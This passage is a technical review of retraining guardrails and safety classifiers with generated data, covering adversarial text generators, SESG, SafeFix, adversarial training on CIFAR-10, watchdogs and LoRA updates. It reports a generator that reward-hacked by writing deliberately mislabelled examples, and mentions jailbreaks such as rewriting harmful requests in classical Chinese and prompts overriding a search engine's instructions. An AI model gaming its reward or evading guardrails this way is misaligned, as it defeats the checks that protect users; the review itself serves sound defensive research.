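- It ignores the instruction and writes an openly harmful prompt. The classifier gives "harmless" a probability of 0.01, so the reward is 4.61.

The generator receives the highest reward when the classifier is right about a text and the label is wrong. Ilin and colleagues read the generator's output and found that it had learned to write unsafe text when asked for safe text, and vice versa. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the model gets a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

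The classifier's scores on ToxicChat, a public test set of real user prompts, are below. F1 depends on the classifier's threshold. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises performance over all thresholds. Both are out of 100.

| Training data | F1 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned public datasets | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| Plus 10,000 examples from the fine-tuned generator | 57.2 | 78.3 |
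| Plus 10,000 examples after reinforcement learning | 56.6 | 77.6 |
| Plus 10,000 examples after more reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 69.4 |

The fine-tuned generator helped somewhat. The classifier got better at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones, although its threshold no longer suited ToxicChat. Its F1 rose by two to four points on three other test sets. Reinforcement learning brought no further improvement, and more of it clearly made results worse. An obvious fix would be to reward the generator only when an independent judge agrees with the label, but the generator might then learn to produce examples that the judge mislabels.

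Reinforcement learning can also destroy the variety of the generator's output. Ilin and colleagues saw the generator collapse when the rewards were too uniform and the training method did little to keep it close to its earlier version. A collapsed generator writes strings of asterisks or repeats the same sentence. They therefore chose a method that penalizes the generator for drifting too far from its earlier version.

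Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *Fence*, also set two models against each other, but their aim was to make the generated text realistic. They work at JPMorgan Chase, which needed guardrails for two internal tools, a search engine for financial reports and a chatbot about cash management. The procedure doesn't require any observed failures. Its input is a few hundred harmless queries from real users and a written definition of what the guardrail should block. It then repeats three steps:

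1. A language model, the generator, writes queries that violate the definition.
2. Another language model, the discriminator, receives a real query and a generated one, decides which is which, and explains its decision.
3. An optimiser collects the features that gave the generated queries away and rewrites the generator's instructions to avoid them.

The loop rewrites only the generator's instructions, not its weights. It stops when rewriting no longer helps or after a fixed number of rounds. It produced 500 unsafe examples for the search engine and 250 for the chatbot.

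The generated queries need to be realistic because all of them are unsafe and all the real ones are harmless. If the generated queries were slightly too polished, the guardrail could learn to block polished writing. The discriminator showed the same confusion. When the researchers let its instructions change too, it gradually shifted from detecting generated queries to detecting harmful ones, so they kept its instructions fixed. Ilin and colleagues took a similar risk at an earlier stage, when they used models without safety restrictions to write unsafe queries and restricted models to write safe ones. A classifier trained on those queries could partly learn which model wrote a text. SESG is less exposed to this risk because it applies the same rewriting rules to harmful and harmless requests.

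Lakara and colleagues compared the full loop with a single pass through the generator, testing only on real, human-labelled queries. They measured macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe queries. The full loop raised it from 0.86 to 0.92 for attempts to override the search engine's instructions, and from 0.45 to 0.66 for off-topic questions to the chatbot. The off-topic test had only 200 queries, 46 of them unsafe. A guardrail that blocked nothing would score about 0.44 on it, so the single pass had produced almost useless training data, and the full loop's guardrail is still fairly weak. The same people built the method and the tests on private data, so nobody else can easily check the result.

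### Images of the conditions that cause errors

Generated images have to show the condition that caused the error, such as snow on a sign, and their correct labels have to be known. A simulator makes this easy because it draws each image from a list of settings that also determines the label.

Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, built an early system of this kind, SEDE, together with IEE, a company that makes sensors for car interiors. The neural networks in question look at the driver and estimate which way the head is turned or where the features of the face are. SEDE starts from real photographs that a network got wrong:

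1. It groups the photographs by how the network's internal units contributed to the output, on the assumption that errors with the same cause look alike inside the network.
2. For each group, it searches for simulator settings that produce similar images. It looks first for a varied set, then for images near these that the network gets wrong, and finally for one very similar image that the network gets right for each of the wrong ones.
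3. A rule-learning algorithm compares the settings of the wrong and right images and derives a rule, for instance that the network fails when the head is turned by more than about 50 degrees.
4. The simulator draws new images that satisfy the rule and labels them automatically. Engineers fine-tune the network on these and on part of the original training set.

The correctly classified image in step 2 serves much the same purpose as the harmless prompt about tracking apps. If every failing image shows a turned head and blue eyes, the rule could wrongly give eye colour as the cause. If the network correctly classifies a near-identical image with blue eyes, eye colour isn't the cause. SEDE uses this comparison to find the rule, whereas SESG trains the guardrail directly on both kinds of example.

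Fahmy and colleagues report that retraining raised accuracy by 18 percentage points in the best case. The method also depends on what the simulator can draw. If drivers' reflective glasses cause the errors and the simulator has no setting for glasses, the search cannot find the cause.

Image generators that follow written instructions have since made simulators less necessary. *SafeFix* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses one to alter real training photographs. It targets attributes that appear in fewer than 5% of images and for which the classifier's accuracy is more than one percentage point below its overall accuracy. The generator changes those attributes but keeps the outlines of the original photograph, so the rest of the image and its label should stay the same. A separate model that can answer questions about images checks that the new attribute is present and the label is still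 correct. *SafeFix* then adds the images that pass to the training set and retrains the classifier.

One of the two tests used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with 80,000 images for training and 20,000 for validation. The classifier had to decide whether a person was wearing lipstick. Red hair, brown skin and sad expressions were rare and caused errors, so the generator added them to other photographs. With 1,000 new images, the accuracy of one network, a ResNet, rose from 90.7% to 91.7%, and the number of rare attributes with poor accuracy fell from 10 to 4. The other test used 13,000 photographs of ten kinds of object, such as desks and coffee mugs, and targeted pink objects and fabric textures. Accuracy rose from 69.9% to 74.8% on pink objects and from 65.9% to 75.6% on fabric, and the number of rare attributes with poor accuracy fell from 13 to 7.

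These gains are less certain than they look. The object test used 2,600 validation photographs, and a rare attribute can appear in at most 130 of them. The percentages for pink objects fit an increase from 72 to 77 correct answers out of 103. Xu and colleagues also used the same photographs to find the weak attributes and to measure the repair. Some attributes will have looked weak partly by chance, and those would tend to improve after any retraining. The number of weak attributes also depends on the thresholds used to define them.

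A comparison of two hair colours in a second network, CLIP, is more informative. Both colours were rare, but only yellow hair was error-prone. Adding images with yellow hair raised accuracy on yellow-haired people by 5.1 points, while adding images with red hair lowered accuracy on red-haired people by 0.8 points. The drop is small and might be chance, but the contrast supports generating examples from observed failures rather than from everything rare.

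### Checking the generated examples

A generator can change more than it was supposed to. If it adds so much snow to a 30 km/h sign that the digits disappear, the image no longer justifies the label "30". Xu and colleagues describe a similar problem with ordinary image generators, which may return a man with black hair when asked for a woman with red hair. Rewriting text can also remove its harm. A request for help with violence, rewritten in classical Chinese and full of allusions, may become an innocent question about history. Ming and colleagues discard a rewritten request if a reader could reasonably take it as innocent, and they use the literary framing rule sparingly because it often has this effect.

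SESG checks each example separately before training. It first confirms that the record is complete and correctly formatted, then checks the label using the judge instructions derived from the staff's definition. Examples that fail go back to the generator for repair. Ilin and colleagues have several language models vote on each example's label and drop the example if the majority confidently disagrees.

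They also tested a filter that needs less compute, which keeps only generated examples that closely resemble real ones. A classifier trained on a million unfiltered examples scored an F1 of 55 on ToxicChat, and one trained on the filtered subset scored 77. In a related experiment, adding 100,000 unfiltered examples raised the score on this test set from 49 to 59, but adding a million raised it only to 55. The filter may have worked partly because it selected examples resembling ToxicChat, which was also the test set. For a new attack with only a few real examples, the same filter would remove much of the variety that the generator was meant to add.

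Filters based on loss carry a similar risk. Discarding the 20% of examples with the highest loss removes many wrong labels, but correctly labelled failure cases also tend to have high loss, because the classifier gets them wrong. A team that filtered its failure cases this way before retraining could discard the ones it most needed.

In SafeFix, between 70% and 80% of edited images passed the check. The check was over 90% accurate for hair colour and skin tone, but for facial expressions one of the two checking models was only about 80% accurate. The measured benefit of the check was small. With 1,000 new images, the ResNet reached 91.35% without the check and 91.69% with it, and with 5,000 there was almost no difference. A classifier can tolerate some random labelling errors, but systematic ones, like those from the reward-hacking generator, do more harm because they all bias it in the same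 direction.

A person should still read a sample. Ilin and colleagues discovered the reward hacking by reading the output, after the scores had failed to improve. Reading a random 200 of SESG's 4,000 examples would take an hour or two. If none of them has a wrong label, the error rate is probably below 1.5% (with 95% confidence), or at most about 60 wrong labels in the batch.

Some faults are visible only across a whole batch. For example, a thousand correctly labelled prompts may all be about the same crime or open with the same phrase. SESG therefore checks each batch as well as each example. The harmless half must contain the intended share of difficult examples, and a batch for a new jailbreak technique must cover all ten categories of harm. If a batch fails, the generator supplies what is missing. These checks count categories, so they would miss nearly identical wording across all the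 fraud prompts. A team could compare the examples with each other to measure this repetition, then remove near-duplicates.

Checking the generated examples can't make up for ones the generator is unable to write. SESG handled 14 of the 15 new threats Sangfor faced between April and June 2026. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. SESG failed on it twice and then, as its rules require, passed it to the security staff. Ming and colleagues explain that the three language models write poorly in such languages, which lowers the quality of the whole batch. Automatic judges are likely to have the same weakness. SESG also handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it can't yet produce training data for attacks that build up over a long conversation.

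Xu and colleagues raise the same concern about images. If the image generator draws some groups of people badly and the checking model also recognises them badly, the new training data can reinforce the bias it was supposed to correct. The team then needs examples that people have written or photographed, labelled by somebody who knows the language or group.

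## Generated data and robustness to adversarial perturbations

Neither a generator that imitates observed failures nor a person taking photographs will normally produce an adversarial perturbation. An attacker computes one from the classifier itself, by finding the tiny change to each pixel that most increases the classifier's error. This nearly always works against ordinary image classifiers. In late 2020, the public ranking in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* listed a network with ordinary training as 94.78% accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.00% accurate on perturbed ones.

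The main defence is adversarial training, which trains the classifier on perturbed images with their correct labels. It works much better with more images than the usual datasets contain, and generative models can supply the extra images.

### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training looks for the classifier that solves this problem:

min_θ Σᵢ max_{x′ ∈ S(xᵢ)} L(f_θ(x′), yᵢ)

- xᵢ is a training image and yᵢ is its correct label. Σ adds up the results for all training images.
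- θ stands for the classifier's parameters, and f_θ(x′) is the classifier's output for an image x′.
- L is the loss, which is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability.
- S(xᵢ) is the set of perturbed images that the attacker may use, meaning every image within a distance ε of xᵢ.
- max picks the image in that set with the highest loss, and min adjusts the parameters to make this worst loss as low as possible.

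Researchers mostly measure the distance in one of two ways. The ℓ₂ distance is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single number in the image. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets every value change by at most 8, which is hard to see.

A linear classifier with two input features illustrates how much an attacker must change an input to flip the verdict. Its score is 3x₁ + 4x₂ plus a constant, and its verdict depends on whether the score is positive. Suppose an input scores 1. Changing the input by (δ₁, δ₂) changes the score by 3δ₁ + 4δ₂, so the verdict flips when this sum is −1 or less.

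With a Euclidean limit, the attacker should move the input directly opposite the weight vector (3, 4). This vector has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so each unit of distance lowers the score by 5. The score reaches zero at a distance of 1/5 = 0.2, with the change (−0.12, −0.16). With an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can lower both inputs by the full amount at once, so each unit lowers the score by 3 + 4 = 7. The attacker can flip the verdict once the limit exceeds 1/7, or about 0.143.

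If the limit is 0.1 per coordinate, the worst possible score is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so the verdict doesn't change. But a standard classifier of this kind would give the correct label a probability of 0.57 instead of 0.73, raising the loss from 0.31 to 0.55. Adversarial training is designed to lower this worst-case loss instead of the original loss used in ordinary training.

Neural networks have no such formula for the worst case, so the training program searches for it. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) uses ten steps per image. At each step, the program computes whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss, moves every value by 2/255 in that direction, and pulls back any value past the limit. It updates the classifier after the tenth step. Each image therefore takes about eleven rounds of computation instead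 of one.

### Why robustness needs more images

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Suppose a linear classifier trained on too few photographs has, by chance, learned a useless weight of 0.01 or −0.01 for every number. If each number changes by 8/255 in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel and the classifier's score typically shifts by about 0.02. An attacker who chooses each direction to match the sign of the weight shifts the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96.

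The useless weights hardly affect ordinary accuracy, but they can greatly reduce robust accuracy. More data shrinks them slowly. In simple models like this one, halving the chance error in a weight takes about four times as much data. Neural networks are more complicated but show a similar gap between ordinary and robust accuracy. Huang and colleagues describe how robust accuracy on new images can start to fall during adversarial training while the training loss keeps improving and ordinary accuracy holds steady.

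By 2020, the best way to improve robustness to adversarial perturbations was to train on more real photographs. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, the top network's robust accuracy was 65.87% with the extra photographs and 57.14% without them. The photographs came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection that its owners later withdrew because it contained offensive images.

In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) replaced the extra photographs with generated images. They first trained a generative model and an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 original training photographs. The generative model then produced new images, and the classifier labelled them. They then trained a new classifier adversarially on a mixture of original and generated images.

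A large network reached 63.58% with a million generated images, and 66.10% with 100 million and a longer training run. The second result was slightly higher than the earlier record with extra real photographs, but its training data still included the original photographs. In a separate comparison with a smaller network, a million generated images alone gave better robustness than the 50,000 originals alone, though mixing the two worked best.

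A generator can improve robustness even when it has learned only from the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier. It adds no new observations of the world, but it fills in plausible images between the ones it has seen. Gowal and colleagues checked this by finding the nearest neighbour of each generated image among the training photographs, the test photographs and the other generated images. Ideally, each group would supply a third of the neighbours. For their best generator, the shares were 29%, 29% and 42%. For mixup, an older method that blends pairs of training photographs, 90% of the neighbours were training photographs, so blending adds little variety. Mixup also brings little or no gain in robustness.

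Even unrealistic generated images can improve robustness. Gowal and colleagues generated extremely blurry images from a simple statistical description of each class, and these raised robust accuracy from 54.44% to 55.37%. The gain is small and comes from the best of several mixtures they tried, but it suggests that variety has some value even without detail. Imperfect labels can work too. The ordinary classifier that supplied the labels was 95.68% accurate, and when the researchers replaced it with one that was about 74% accurate, a large network still reached 59.83% robust accuracy.

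### Later results and their cost

Of the generators Gowal and colleagues tried, a diffusion model worked best. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images and can then create new images from pure noise. Better diffusion models and many more images have raised robust accuracy further. Huang and colleagues compile these CIFAR-10 results, all at the 8/255 limit. The WideResNets are convolutional networks, and the vision transformer is a newer design.

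| Generated images | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet, 34 layers | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| 1 million | WideResNet, 28 layers | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| 20 million | WideResNet, 28 layers | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| 50 million | WideResNet, 70 layers | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 50 million | Vision transformer | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| 50 million, plus the diffusion model's internal representations | Vision transformer | 95.13% | 72.03% |

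The networks and the length of training also change from row to row, so the gains don't come from the images alone. The two rows with 28-layer networks are the easiest to compare. The second used twenty times as many images and six times as much training, and gained four points. Doubling the training time with only a million images gained 0.6 points, so the additional images probably account for much of the rest.

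The last row shows Huang and colleagues' own method, which uses the diffusion model's images and also trains the classifier so that its internal representation of a perturbed photograph resembles the diffusion model's representation of the original. Matching the representations added 0.7 points with 50 million generated images, and 2.4 points in a different network trained without generated images.

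To estimate how much further robustness could improve, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted formulas to 238 training runs that varied the size of the network and the amount and quality of the data. One of their networks beat the previous robustness record after training only on synthetic images and seeing each one once. But their formulas predict that current methods would need thousands of years on a leading supercomputer to match human robustness.

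The best robust accuracies on the RobustBench ranking are now around 74%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 robust networks for CIFAR-10 at this limit and gives the top one, which uses an add-on called MeanSparse, a robust accuracy of 75.28%. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, who maintain the ranking, lists the same network at 73.10%, behind one by Bartoldson and colleagues at 73.71%. By either paper's figures, an attacker can still change the classifier's verdict on roughly a fifth of the photographs it would otherwise get right.

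Bunzel mainly examines how much ordinary accuracy robust networks give up. The MeanSparse network classifies 93.6% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network. Some of that difference comes from the design of the networks. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, robust networks scored an average of 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 points lower on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. These averages are rough because about half of the matches in the whole study are approximate.

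The loss of ordinary accuracy matters in a deployed system because most inputs are not attacks. If every attack succeeds against the ordinary network, the robust one makes fewer errors overall only when more than about 7% of inputs are attacks, which is far more than a traffic sign classifier is likely to encounter. A team might still accept the loss, since an error chosen by an attacker can do more damage than a random one. Generated data also reduces the loss, as ordinary accuracy in Huang and colleagues' table rises along with robust accuracy.

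### Ordinary images and rejected inputs

None of this is evidence for retraining on rejected inputs. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Gowal and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, the images came from a generative model trained on the original training set. The researchers used no monitor, collected no failure cases, and measured robustness on test images from the same dataset.

Copying the recipe into a retraining loop would cause a problem with labels. Gowal and colleagues let an ordinary classifier label the generated images, and their theoretical explanation assumes, among other conditions, that this classifier is accurate. A safety classifier is wrong on its failure cases by definition, so using it to label their variants would repeat the errors of self-labelling.

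The content would also differ, because a generator that has seen only clear signs will draw more clear signs. Adversarial training on these makes the classifier more stable around clear signs but may do nothing for the conditions that made the monitor reject an image. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs in very thick artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Croce and colleagues add that adversarial training helps on average across all the types of damage in that test set, so fog is an unfavourable case, but it is also a condition that a car's monitor should reject.

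One experiment by Gowal and colleagues is more encouraging for the loop. They treated one generator's output as real data and trained classifiers on the blurry images described above, with only 1% of the training images coming from that generator. They varied how many of the ten classes this 1% covered. Robust accuracy on new images from the same generator rose with coverage, especially in large networks. At full coverage, the largest network was 17 points ahead of the smallest. A small share of relevant images can thus make a big difference if the network is large enough, and failure cases are likely to make up only a small share of the training data. But the relevant images in this experiment were typical examples of each class, so we can only guess whether difficult ones would work as well.

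### Generated images that sharpen the monitor

Two papers from 2021 resemble the loop more closely because they include a monitor, called a watchdog. They use generated images to improve the watchdog and leave the classifier behind it unchanged.

Amigo, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Cascade Watchdog*, work with handwritten digits. Their watchdog starts with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Because it has trained only on digits, it reconstructs other images poorly, and the watchdog rejects any image with a reconstruction error above 5. This misses images that happen to resemble digits, so the researchers add a second layer:

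1. A generator alters each training digit to produce an image close to the autoencoder's limit. The best setting gave an average error of 4.14, so the autoencoder would accept a typical generated image.
2. A second classifier learns to separate the original digits from the altered ones, all of which carry the label "outlier".
3. In use, an image has to pass the autoencoder and then the second classifier.

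The watchdog's test set contained 10,000 new digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing. The autoencoder rejected 9,347 of the clothing pictures. On average over ten runs, the second classifier caught 40% of the remaining 653 without rejecting any digits. With its strictest setting, it caught 77%, or about 240 more pictures, but also rejected 3% of the digits, or about 300. That is a poor trade-off unless outliers are common or dangerous. The 77% is also unstable, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between runs.

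The second paper, *Generatively Augmented Neural Network Watchdog for Image Classification Networks* (Bui, Amigo and Marks, 2021), applies the same idea to German traffic signs. Its test set mixed 12,600 signs with 20,000 photographs of unrelated things. Without a watchdog, accuracy fell to about a third, because the classifier had to assign every photograph to one of 43 sign classes. The two-layer watchdog improved accuracy considerably, although the paper shows the improvement as curves and doesn't give a single error rate. The sign classifier was trained separately on ordinary sign images.

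Neither paper tests adversarial perturbations. Telling clothing and frogs from digits and signs is also much easier than telling a damaged sign from a clean one. Bui and colleagues mention that generated images could be used to train an extra "unrecognised" class in the classifier, which would bring the method closer to a retraining loop, but they don't try it.

Adversarial training labels a slightly altered 7 as a 7 so that the classifier learns to recognise it, whereas the watchdog's training data labels an altered 7 as an outlier. Both labels can be reasonable if the outlier has been altered more, but a team using both methods would need to decide how much alteration makes an image an outlier. Otherwise, the watchdog will learn to reject images that the classifier has just learned to recognise.

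### Text has no small distance

The min-max objective lets the attacker search the whole set S(x), so it assumes that the label stays correct for every input in that set. This holds for images because a picture still shows the same thing when no colour value changes by more than 8/255, but text has no equivalent limit.

The first difficulty is that text is discrete. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but can only change text by replacing, adding or removing whole characters or words, so a search that makes small changes to every input value doesn't carry over directly from images.

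The second is that a small edit can reverse the meaning. "How do I make sure the neighbour's dog never eats rat poison?" is a harmless question, but deleting "never" makes it harmful. A paraphrase can also change every word and keep the meaning, as when attackers rewrite harmful requests in classical Chinese. If S(x) contained all texts within a few edits of x, it would include many with a different label and leave out most of the attacks that matter.

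An alternative is to measure distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that SESG compares to find new topics. These numbers can change gradually, so the min-max objective can be applied to them mathematically. But a slightly altered embedding usually doesn't correspond to any actual text, and similar embeddings often reflect a shared topic more than a shared intent. In the tracking-app example, a distance limit large enough to include distant paraphrases of the spying question would probably also include the victim's question.

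Engineers who train guardrails therefore have a language model write the variants, and they check the labels separately. The reinforcement learning experiment at Apple can be seen as an attempt at the max step for text. With no distance limit to keep the labels correct, it ended in reward hacking.

Even with images, a perturbation within the limit can change the correct label. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), earlier research on CIFAR-10 found that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, partly because some perturbed images also fool people. This is a minor flaw, and robust accuracy is otherwise a clear measure for images. Guardrails have no agreed limit within which to search for attacks, so researchers usually report how often particular attacks succeed.

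### Attacks made for the new version

A classifier retrained on the perturbed inputs that fooled it can classify all of them correctly without being any more robust.

In the linear example, the old weights were (3, 4) and an input scored 1. An attacker lowers the two coordinates by 0.123 and 0.164, a distance of 0.205, which lowers the score by 1.025 and flips the verdict. Suppose retraining changes the weights to (4, 3) and the original input still scores 1. The same attack now lowers the score by only 0.984, so the verdict stays the same. But the length of the weights is still 5, so the verdict can still be flipped at a distance of 0.2, and the attacker can do so by swapping the two changes. A test that replayed the stored attack would therefore show a complete repair, even though a newly computed attack would work at the same distance as before.

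Some defences create the same illusion of robustness by interfering with the search for an attack. Most attacks follow the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to small changes in the input. If the gradient is zero nearly everywhere, or if the classifier adds random noise each time it runs, the search fails even though nearby inputs still fool the classifier. Huang and colleagues retested an earlier classifier that relied on such noise, and its robust accuracy dropped substantially when the attack accounted for the randomness.

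RobustBench therefore accepts only classifiers that have usable gradients, contain no randomness and don't run their own optimisation on each input. It tests them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The 2020 ranking shows why a common test was necessary, since four of its methods had a robust accuracy below 2% even though their developers had published them as ways to improve robustness or classification.

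With a standard test, developers can end up with a defence that works against AutoAttack and little else. Croce and colleagues therefore also invite attacks designed for a particular defence, and aim to list the best known robust accuracy for each network. This probably explains the two MeanSparse figures. Bunzel reports the AutoAttack result, and the maintainers' lower figure probably comes from an attack designed for the add-on. On the maintainers' list, the add-on shows no benefit. The top MeanSparse network scores 73.10%, while a network of the same architecture without the add-on scores 73.71%. For another architecture, the figures are 68.94% with it and 71.07% without it.

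A team that retrains its classifier repeatedly therefore has to compute new attacks against each version, and somebody who knows what changed should try to exploit the change. This takes much longer than replaying a stored list of attacks, and the extra time adds up for a team that retrains every week.

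## Updating the classifier and deciding whether to release it

Once a team has a batch of checked examples, it can either adjust the deployed classifier or train a new one from the general-purpose model it was built on, using the old and new data together. Adjusting takes seconds or minutes, while starting again takes hours. The choice also affects how much the classifier forgets and how easily the team can undo a bad update.

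### Adjusting the deployed model or training a new one

Yang and colleagues update AdaptiveGuard with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a large matrix of weights, W. LoRA adds to it the product of two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A

If W has 768 rows and 768 columns, it contains 589,824 numbers. Yang and colleagues use r = 32, so B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows. Together, B and A contain 49,152 numbers, about 8% as many as W, and training changes only these. The scaling factor α is also 32, which makes the fraction equal to 1.

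Such updates take little compute. AdaptiveGuard has only 137 million parameters, and each update used one jailbreak prompt and took 0.6 seconds and 1.3 GB of memory. Across ten types of attack, the guardrail needed a median of two updates to reach its best result. The updates also caused little forgetting, as its F1 score on 954 ordinary prompts stayed near 85% and moved by no more than 0.4 points while it learned each attack.

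Yang and colleagues also tried full fine-tuning, which changes every weight. It blocked all the jailbreaks held back for testing, but F1 on ordinary prompts dropped to 80%, and they conclude that LoRA preserves earlier knowledge better. But the fully fine-tuned guardrail had probably just learned to block nearly everything, since every update prompt was harmful and blocking everything would fit the training data. Blocking all the ordinary prompts, 640 unsafe and 314 safe, would give an F1 of about 80.3% if unsafe prompts count as the positives, and the guardrail scored between 80.0% and 80.1% after each of the ten attacks. LoRA's smaller tendency to overblock is useful, but a fair comparison would need harmless prompts in the updates.

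In another test, they updated a single guardrail on all ten attacks, one after another. It blocked every held-out prompt of each type, and they take this as evidence that it still blocks earlier attacks after later updates. But they tested each type right after training on it and do not report retesting the first attack after training on the tenth.

SESG, the system behind Sangfor's guardrail, starts again every time. Ming and colleagues train all the weights of the same base model, Qwen3-1.7B, on the examples kept from every round so far, presumably together with the roughly 200,000 records used for the first version. (One remark in their paper has training start from the deployed version, which contradicts both the detailed description and the listed settings.)

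| | Add-on to deployed weights (AdaptiveGuard) | New model each round (SESG) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of model | 137 million parameters | 1.7 billion parameters |
| Cost of training | 0.6 seconds per prompt | About 6 hours on eight H100 processors |
| Protection against forgetting | Original weights stay frozen | Old examples stay in the training set |
| Undoing the last update | Restore a saved copy of the add-on | Restore the previous model |
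| Undoing an older update | Retrain everything that came after it | Remove its data before the next round |

The resources the systems use are not directly comparable because the models differ so much in size. On the four new threats that AdaptiveGuard detected in Ming and colleagues' tests, its LoRA updates were sometimes faster than SESG's rounds but always ended with a lower F1, although both systems trained on the same batches. The guardrails also differ, so these results are only weak evidence about LoRA.

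The last row of the table matters most if a team discovers a contaminated batch a month late. If the team keeps adjusting the same add-on, each update builds on the one before, and deleting the add-on also deletes everything the guardrail has learned since its original training. A team that starts from the base model can drop the bad batch and train as usual, but it has to store all its old examples, which may be awkward if they contain customers' messages.

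### Which new examples to keep

A guardrail can learn more from one half of a batch than the other, even when the batch has equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. Before its update on gambling, Sangfor's guardrail caught only 42.6% of harmful gambling requests and blocked 17.8% of harmless ones, so it had much more to learn from the harmful examples. SESG therefore uses the deployed guardrail to sort the batch.

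The guardrail judges each record c eight times, with some randomness in its choice of verdict. The system counts the wrong verdicts, e(c), and averages the probability that the guardrail gave to the verdicts it chose, p̄(c). A record is hard if

e(c) ≥ 1 or p̄(c) ≤ 0.8

and easy otherwise. SESG keeps every hard record. For each label y, harmful or harmless, it then adds a random sample of easy records, of size

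min(ρ_y × H_y, E_y)

where H_y and E_y are the numbers of hard and easy records with that label. The rate ρ_y is 0.5 for the label that the guardrail already handles better and 0.25 for the other.

Suppose 1,200 of a batch's 2,000 harmful records and 400 of its 2,000 harmless records are hard. The system keeps these 1,600 and adds 0.25 × 1,200 = 300 easy harmful records and 0.5 × 400 = 200 easy harmless ones. The ratio of harmful to harmless records falls from 3 to 1 among the hard records to 2.5 to 1 (1,500 to 600) in the final set. With the rates reversed, it would rise to 3.6 to 1 (1,800 to 500). The easy records offset some of the imbalance and also help the guardrail retain what it already does well.

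The caption to the published results describes the rates as shares of the easy records, but the training set sizes fit the formula above, in which the rates are multiples of the number of hard records. The eight repetitions seem unnecessary. The guardrail's first output token is its verdict, so a single pass gives the probability of each verdict, and repeated draws mainly add random noise. A record that the guardrail gets right 95% of the time has about a one in three chance of being counted as hard, because one error in eight draws is enough.

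Ming and colleagues tested the rule on gambling requests, using 357 harmful and 399 harmless test prompts.

| New examples used | Number | Harmful caught | Harmless blocked | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first version) | 0 | 42.58% | 17.79% | 52.42 |
| Full batch | 4,000 | 96.92% | 2.01% | 97.32 |
| Hard records only | 2,080 | 89.92% | 8.77% | 90.06 |
| Rates reversed | 2,980 | 96.64% | 8.02% | 94.00 |
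| SESG's rule | 2,740 | 98.88% | 1.50% | 98.61 |

Dropping the easy records clearly did harm, and reversing the rates raised the share of harmless prompts blocked from 1.50% (6 prompts) to 8.02% (32 prompts). The evidence that the rule beats the full batch is much weaker, at 10 errors instead of 19 among 756 prompts, apparently from one training run each. In the same test on role-play, the rule and the full batch scored almost the same, 98.44 and 98.46.

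The role-play results also probably contain a misprint. The F1 for hard records only is given as 89.37, identical to the share of harmful prompts caught, but recalculating it from the other figures gives about 93.6. If 93.6 is correct, dropping the easy records lowered the role-play F1 by about 5 points, not 9.

So the rule achieves roughly what the full batch does with about a third fewer new examples. This probably doesn't save much. If every round also trains on the original 200,000 records, leaving out 1,260 shortens training by less than 1%. A team with enough computing power could skip the rule and train on the full batch, at least until it has accumulated many more rounds.

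### Comparing versions at the same false positive rate

Retraining can shift all of a classifier's scores up or down, so the old threshold may no longer suit the new version. Suppose the old version blocks every prompt that scores above 0.5, which misses 10% of harmful prompts and blocks 1% of harmless ones. After training on many new attacks, the classifier gives nearly every prompt a slightly higher score. At the same threshold, it now misses 5% of harmful prompts but blocks 3% of harmless ones. Lowering the old version's threshold to 0.4 might have given the same result without retraining.

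To find out whether the new version is better, they have to reset its threshold first:

1. Score 10,000 harmless prompts that were not in the training data.
2. Set the threshold just below the 100th highest score, so that the classifier blocks 1% of them.
3. Measure the miss rate on separate harmful prompts at that threshold.

If the new version now misses 8%, retraining reduced missed harm from 10% to 8%, and the rest of the apparent gain came from blocking more prompts overall, including harmless ones. The sample of harmless prompts has to be large, because with 500 prompts only five would determine the threshold, and another sample could give a quite different one.

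*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes the share of toxic comments that the classifier should catch, at 85%, and lets the false positive rate vary. The system compares recent comments with older ones and starts an update when any of several measures passes its limit, including overall wording, attacks on identity groups, the classifier's uncertainty and the share of toxic comments it misses. It then chooses 800 comments to train a LoRA add-on, reserving 60% of the places for toxic comments that the classifier is likely to miss, 25% for harmless ones it is likely to block, and 15% for uncertain ones.

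In the first test, the classifier trained on older comments from news sites and then judged comments from 2017. The overall wording had hardly changed, but attacks on identity groups had become more common, which triggered an update. The update improved the classifier modestly, raising the share of toxic comments it caught from 84.5% to 87.8%. The false positive rate isn't reported, but calculating it from the other figures shows that it barely changed, from about 21.5% to 21.1%.

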